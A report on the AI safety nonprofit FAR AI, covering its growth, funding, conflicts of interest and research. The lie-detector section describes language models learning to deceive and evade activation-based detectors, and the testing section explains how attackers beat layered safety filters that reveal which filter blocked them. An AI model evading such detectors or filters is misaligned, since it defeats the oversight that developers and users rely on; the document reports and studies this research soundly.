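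## What has the nonprofit model delivered, and what does it cost?

FAR AI has changed form twice. In 2022 it hired contract engineers for other people's projects. By the end of 2023 it was calling itself an "incubator and accelerator". It then had 12 full-time staff, five of them technical, and had produced 13 papers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. It had also set up a computing cluster, which partner organisations could use, and opened a coworking space in Berkeley for about 40 people. Since 2025 Gleave has described it as a pipeline that takes ideas from first experiments to use in commercial AI systems.

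### Growth

FAR AI's spending tripled from $2.8 million in 2023 to $8.6 million in 2024, according to the tax filing on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' accounts. Only about a third of the 2024 total, $3.0 million, went on research programmes. It also spent $1.5 million on grants to outside researchers, $1.1 million on the coworking space and $1.1 million on management. Much of the rest presumably paid for events.

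FAR AI published 12 papers that year, at an average of roughly $250,000 in research spending each. Employing three engineers for a year at the lowest rate in the 2022 launch post would have cost slightly more than that. The average is crude, since some papers take far more work than others and the research budget also covered tests of companies' models. But it suggests that FAR AI was still doing medium-scale research, just more of it.

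By July 2026, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 43 staff, and *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement, reported more than 40 papers in total. Twenty of the 43 were technical staff, about the same share as in 2023, so events, communications and operations have grown roughly as fast as research. FAR AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 during 2026. It opened its first office abroad, in Singapore, in July (*FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*).

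### Passing the baton

By autumn 2025 Gleave no longer expected companies to adopt a successful prototype unprompted. He told The Cognitive Revolution that most safety nonprofits choose one niche and then try to hand off their work, but "there's no one to pick it up".

Gleave gave two explanations for what is missing. The first is a stage of research between an exploratory result and a product, in which somebody tests the idea thoroughly on large models. The second, which departs further from the founding plan, is a reason for companies to act. Some safety measures help the whole field without helping any one company, so governments may have to encourage or require them.

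FAR AI therefore takes on the later stages too. It runs events to build a research field around an idea, tests the idea at scale, tries to persuade developers to use it, and then asks governments to treat it as good practice. Gleave compared this to a start-up, which has to handle both engineering and sales. He admitted that an organisation with one niche can be much more focused.

### How far the lie detectors got

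Gleave's main example was research on dishonest language models. People who rate a model's answers can miss its lies, and training on their ratings may then reward it for lying well. FAR AI's method, as *Avoiding AI Deception* explains, gives the raters a lie detector that flags suspected lies, and the language model then learns from their ratings. The detector is a simple statistical model that uses the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The researchers train the detector on a small number of answers that they know to be honest or deceptive. Such detectors can pick out 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

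The danger is that the language model learns to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. In the first, small-scale experiments, three things helped to prevent this:

- The detector caught a high share of lies.
- The training penalised the model heavily for drifting away from an honest original version.
- The model learned from a fixed set of answers rather than from its own new attempts, which give it more chances to stumble on a lie that the detector misses.

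The detector also relied partly on misleading cues. The researchers acknowledge in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that they could fool it with an example written by hand.

Gleave then wanted to repeat the work on models several orders of magnitude larger, and to try to break the method by training models to be as deceptive as possible. If the method still worked, FAR AI would release more honest versions of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 405B. It could then tell developers they had no reason not to use these versions. Governments could ask companies for a technique at least as good, without prescribing this one.

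The larger experiments have gone fairly well. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) covers Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high. A detector that still caught 99% of lies could not have missed so many, so the training had probably taught the models some lies that the detector missed.

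Results for lie detectors in general look worse on deliberately deceptive models. *Did you lie* describes an outside test of four detectors. On 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, the detectors tended to work better as the models became more capable. But on 13 models trained to lie, detectors that read internal activations, as FAR AI's do, became much less accurate. This is a serious problem because the detectors are meant to catch models that have learned to deceive. Gleave is working on a similar problem with a fellowship from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. According to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, his team will build models with hidden behaviours and develop tools to find and remove them.

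There is much less evidence that companies have adopted the method. Anthropic has tested lie detectors on lies it elicited from open-weight models in 12 settings. Its researchers think a reliable detector would help with many kinds of oversight, although a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. So a frontier company is interested in the problem, but testing detectors is very different from training its products with FAR AI's method.

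Companies may not want a perfectly honest model. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that one group at the February 2026 workshop asked how willing companies would be to release models that never lie, given that this might harm the models' personality. If it does, better experiments won't remove the problem, and FAR AI would need the help from governments that Gleave described.

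### Testing and ranking models

FAR AI reaches companies more directly by testing their safeguards. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team had broken the defences of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, often because of mistakes the companies had made in building them rather than flaws in the methods.

One mistake in systems with several layers of filters is to let the response reveal which filter stopped an attack. If an attack has a 1% chance of getting past each of three filters, and the filters fail independently, it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three. But an attacker who knows which filter stopped the attack can work on one filter at a time and may need only a few hundred attempts. Gleave compared this to guessing a PIN when somebody tells you which digit is wrong. In practice the filters are often versions of the same model, so an attack that beats one will probably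 beat the others.

A company can use advice like this at once, because it improves a product already on sale. According to *Research Scientist*, FAR AI now tests models for developers such as OpenAI before their release, and carries out evaluations for governments, including the European Union's AI Office. This shows that developers and governments use FAR AI's services, but not that companies will adopt a new training method that has drawbacks for them.

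Public comparison is another way to put pressure on companies. In July 2026 FAR AI launched a ranking of the safeguards on leading models, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The notes to Gleave's October 2023 interview on the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show list three ideas of his that FAR AI has now tried: a "consumer report" for model safety, an agency for safety researchers, and a shared computing cluster.

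On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Rankings may therefore be a poor example of work that only a nonprofit will do.

### One dominant funder

FAR AI received $24.3 million in 2024, nearly three times what it spent. Much of this was not for its own research. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million to distribute to other researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*, but FAR AI passed on only $1.5 million that year. Another $1.8 million was for two years of events and outreach, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*.

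*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the organisation's funding commitments for 2025 and thanked "a diverse group of leading organizations", naming Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a single grant from Coefficient Giving of $28.7 million over three years. If the total was close to $30 million, Coefficient Giving provided more than nine-tenths of it.

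FAR AI's funding is probably less varied than it looks in tax records. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* reports 14 grantmakers and $31.5 million in grants between 2022 and 2025. About four-fifths of the money came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage charitable accounts for other donors. The filings don't show who those donors were.

A three-year grant gives FAR AI some protection. It averages $9.6 million a year, more than the whole organisation spent in 2024, and lets researchers plan a long project without applying for money every few months. But one funder could undo most of the expansion by changing its mind. This dependence also complicates Gleave's case for backing neglected ideas, because an agenda that Coefficient Giving finds unconvincing may have trouble getting support from FAR AI too, even if the funder never interferes.

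### A small community

Transformer argues that in escaping the slowness of universities, AI safety researchers have cut themselves off from outside criticism. Funders and researchers often know each other socially and work in the same few buildings, many of them in Berkeley and San Francisco, so a few ideas can come to dominate. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which doesn't make its criticism wrong but shows how hard it is to find an outside observer. FAR AI's coworking space helps people exchange ideas, but it also brings more of them into the same building.

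In one example directly relevant to the lie-detector research, Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI systems with flawed studies of ape language 50 years ago. They worry that people who already fear rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers.

FAR AI can point out that it submits its work to outside review, and some of its 2024 papers were accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences. Many safety groups could not say as much, but conference review has serious problems. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT, and Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Independent experiments are a stronger check. The outside test of lie detectors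 exposed a weakness that a reviewer reading FAR AI's papers could easily have missed.

### Keeping researchers

Two of the four people who led the Fund for Alignment Research in 2022 later joined frontier AI companies, Ethan Perez at Anthropic and Scott Emmons at Google DeepMind. Gleave stayed, and Claudia Shi still appears on FAR AI's website as a collaborator. Grantable lists a 2023 grant of $400,100 to FAR AI for compute and other expenses of Perez's alignment research, so a nonprofit can evidently keep supporting a researcher after a company hires him. It is odd, though, for charity to pay for this when the company has far more money.

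The 2024 tax filing lists two researchers, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Ian McKenzie, among FAR AI's best-paid employees, each with a salary of about $135,000. That was less than the $168,000 median for university staff researchers, and far less than a frontier company pays. By July 2026 neither was on the staff page, which shows turnover but not that researchers are leaving for companies. Some experienced people have stayed, including Tom Tseng and Kellin Pelrine, who both worked on the Go attacks. FAR AI also says its new funding will pay for competitive, long-term positions.

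### Advising the companies it ranks

FAR AI sells advice to AI companies and publicly ranks their models, so it has a conflict of interest. Under the rules in *We are committed to transparency*, it charges companies market rates where practical, discloses paid work, and limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its revenue. In 2024 its entire earned income was $429,091, less than 2% of revenue, so fees from companies were far below the limit.

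The limit also covers charities that act on behalf of AI developers. The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR AI's main supporters, gets support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The rules are unclear on whether money from such a fund counts towards the 10%.

Money is probably not the main pressure. Companies can also withdraw access to unreleased models or stop sending people to FAR AI's events. Asked in 2025 whether FAR AI might become a private regulator, Gleave said it was on good terms with companies and governments because it had no "hard power" over them. He thought that overseeing companies would make it less able to bring people together, and suggested that it could move its regulatory work or its events into a separate organisation. A public ranking is much milder than regulation, but it carries some of the same risk.

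Confidentiality is harder to avoid. FAR AI keeps the right to comment freely on public models and has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. But it signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models. A nonprofit doing such tests may therefore be able to say little more publicly than a company's own safety team.

### Working without the newest models

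David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to work on state-of-the-art models. But some company employees have little more access than academics do. For research like FAR AI's, a downloaded model can be better than a commercial one that outsiders can only query, because researchers can read its activations and retrain it.

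Open-weight models are also close to the best public ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that they were about three months behind in December 2026. That gap is short enough for most medium-scale research. However, companies have stronger models they haven't released, and benchmark scores may not reflect a model's ability to deceive.

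Experiments take time, however, and very large models are expensive to train. The largest model in the Llama experiments of July 2026 came out in July 2024, so the actual delay for those results was two years, and most of it had nothing to do with access.

### Other ways to organise the work

Scientists in other fields have noticed the same gap. In a 2022 *Nature* article, *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, Adam Marblestone and colleagues proposed "focused research organisations". These are for projects, such as building a scientific tool or a large dataset, that need more coordinated engineering than a university group can manage but won't make enough profit for a company. A full-time team works towards fixed technical milestones for a limited period, typically about five years.

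FAR AI is staffed similarly but has no end date or single goal. It can therefore move engineers from a failed project to a new one, as Gleave intended, but nothing forces it to stop a weak agenda. Learning from language feedback was prominent in its 2023 portfolio, while The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 summary of its research lists lie detectors, planning inside neural networks and attacks on safeguards. FAR AI has clearly changed direction, but it is harder to tell whether it dropped old projects because they failed or because the people who cared about them left.

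Redwood Research has focused more narrowly on the control of models that may have harmful aims. Gleave credits Redwood with pioneering the idea and says that FAR AI helped the field to grow by running a conference on it. This successful handover between two nonprofits let Redwood concentrate on research while FAR AI organised events, which suggests that one organisation doesn't have to run the whole pipeline.
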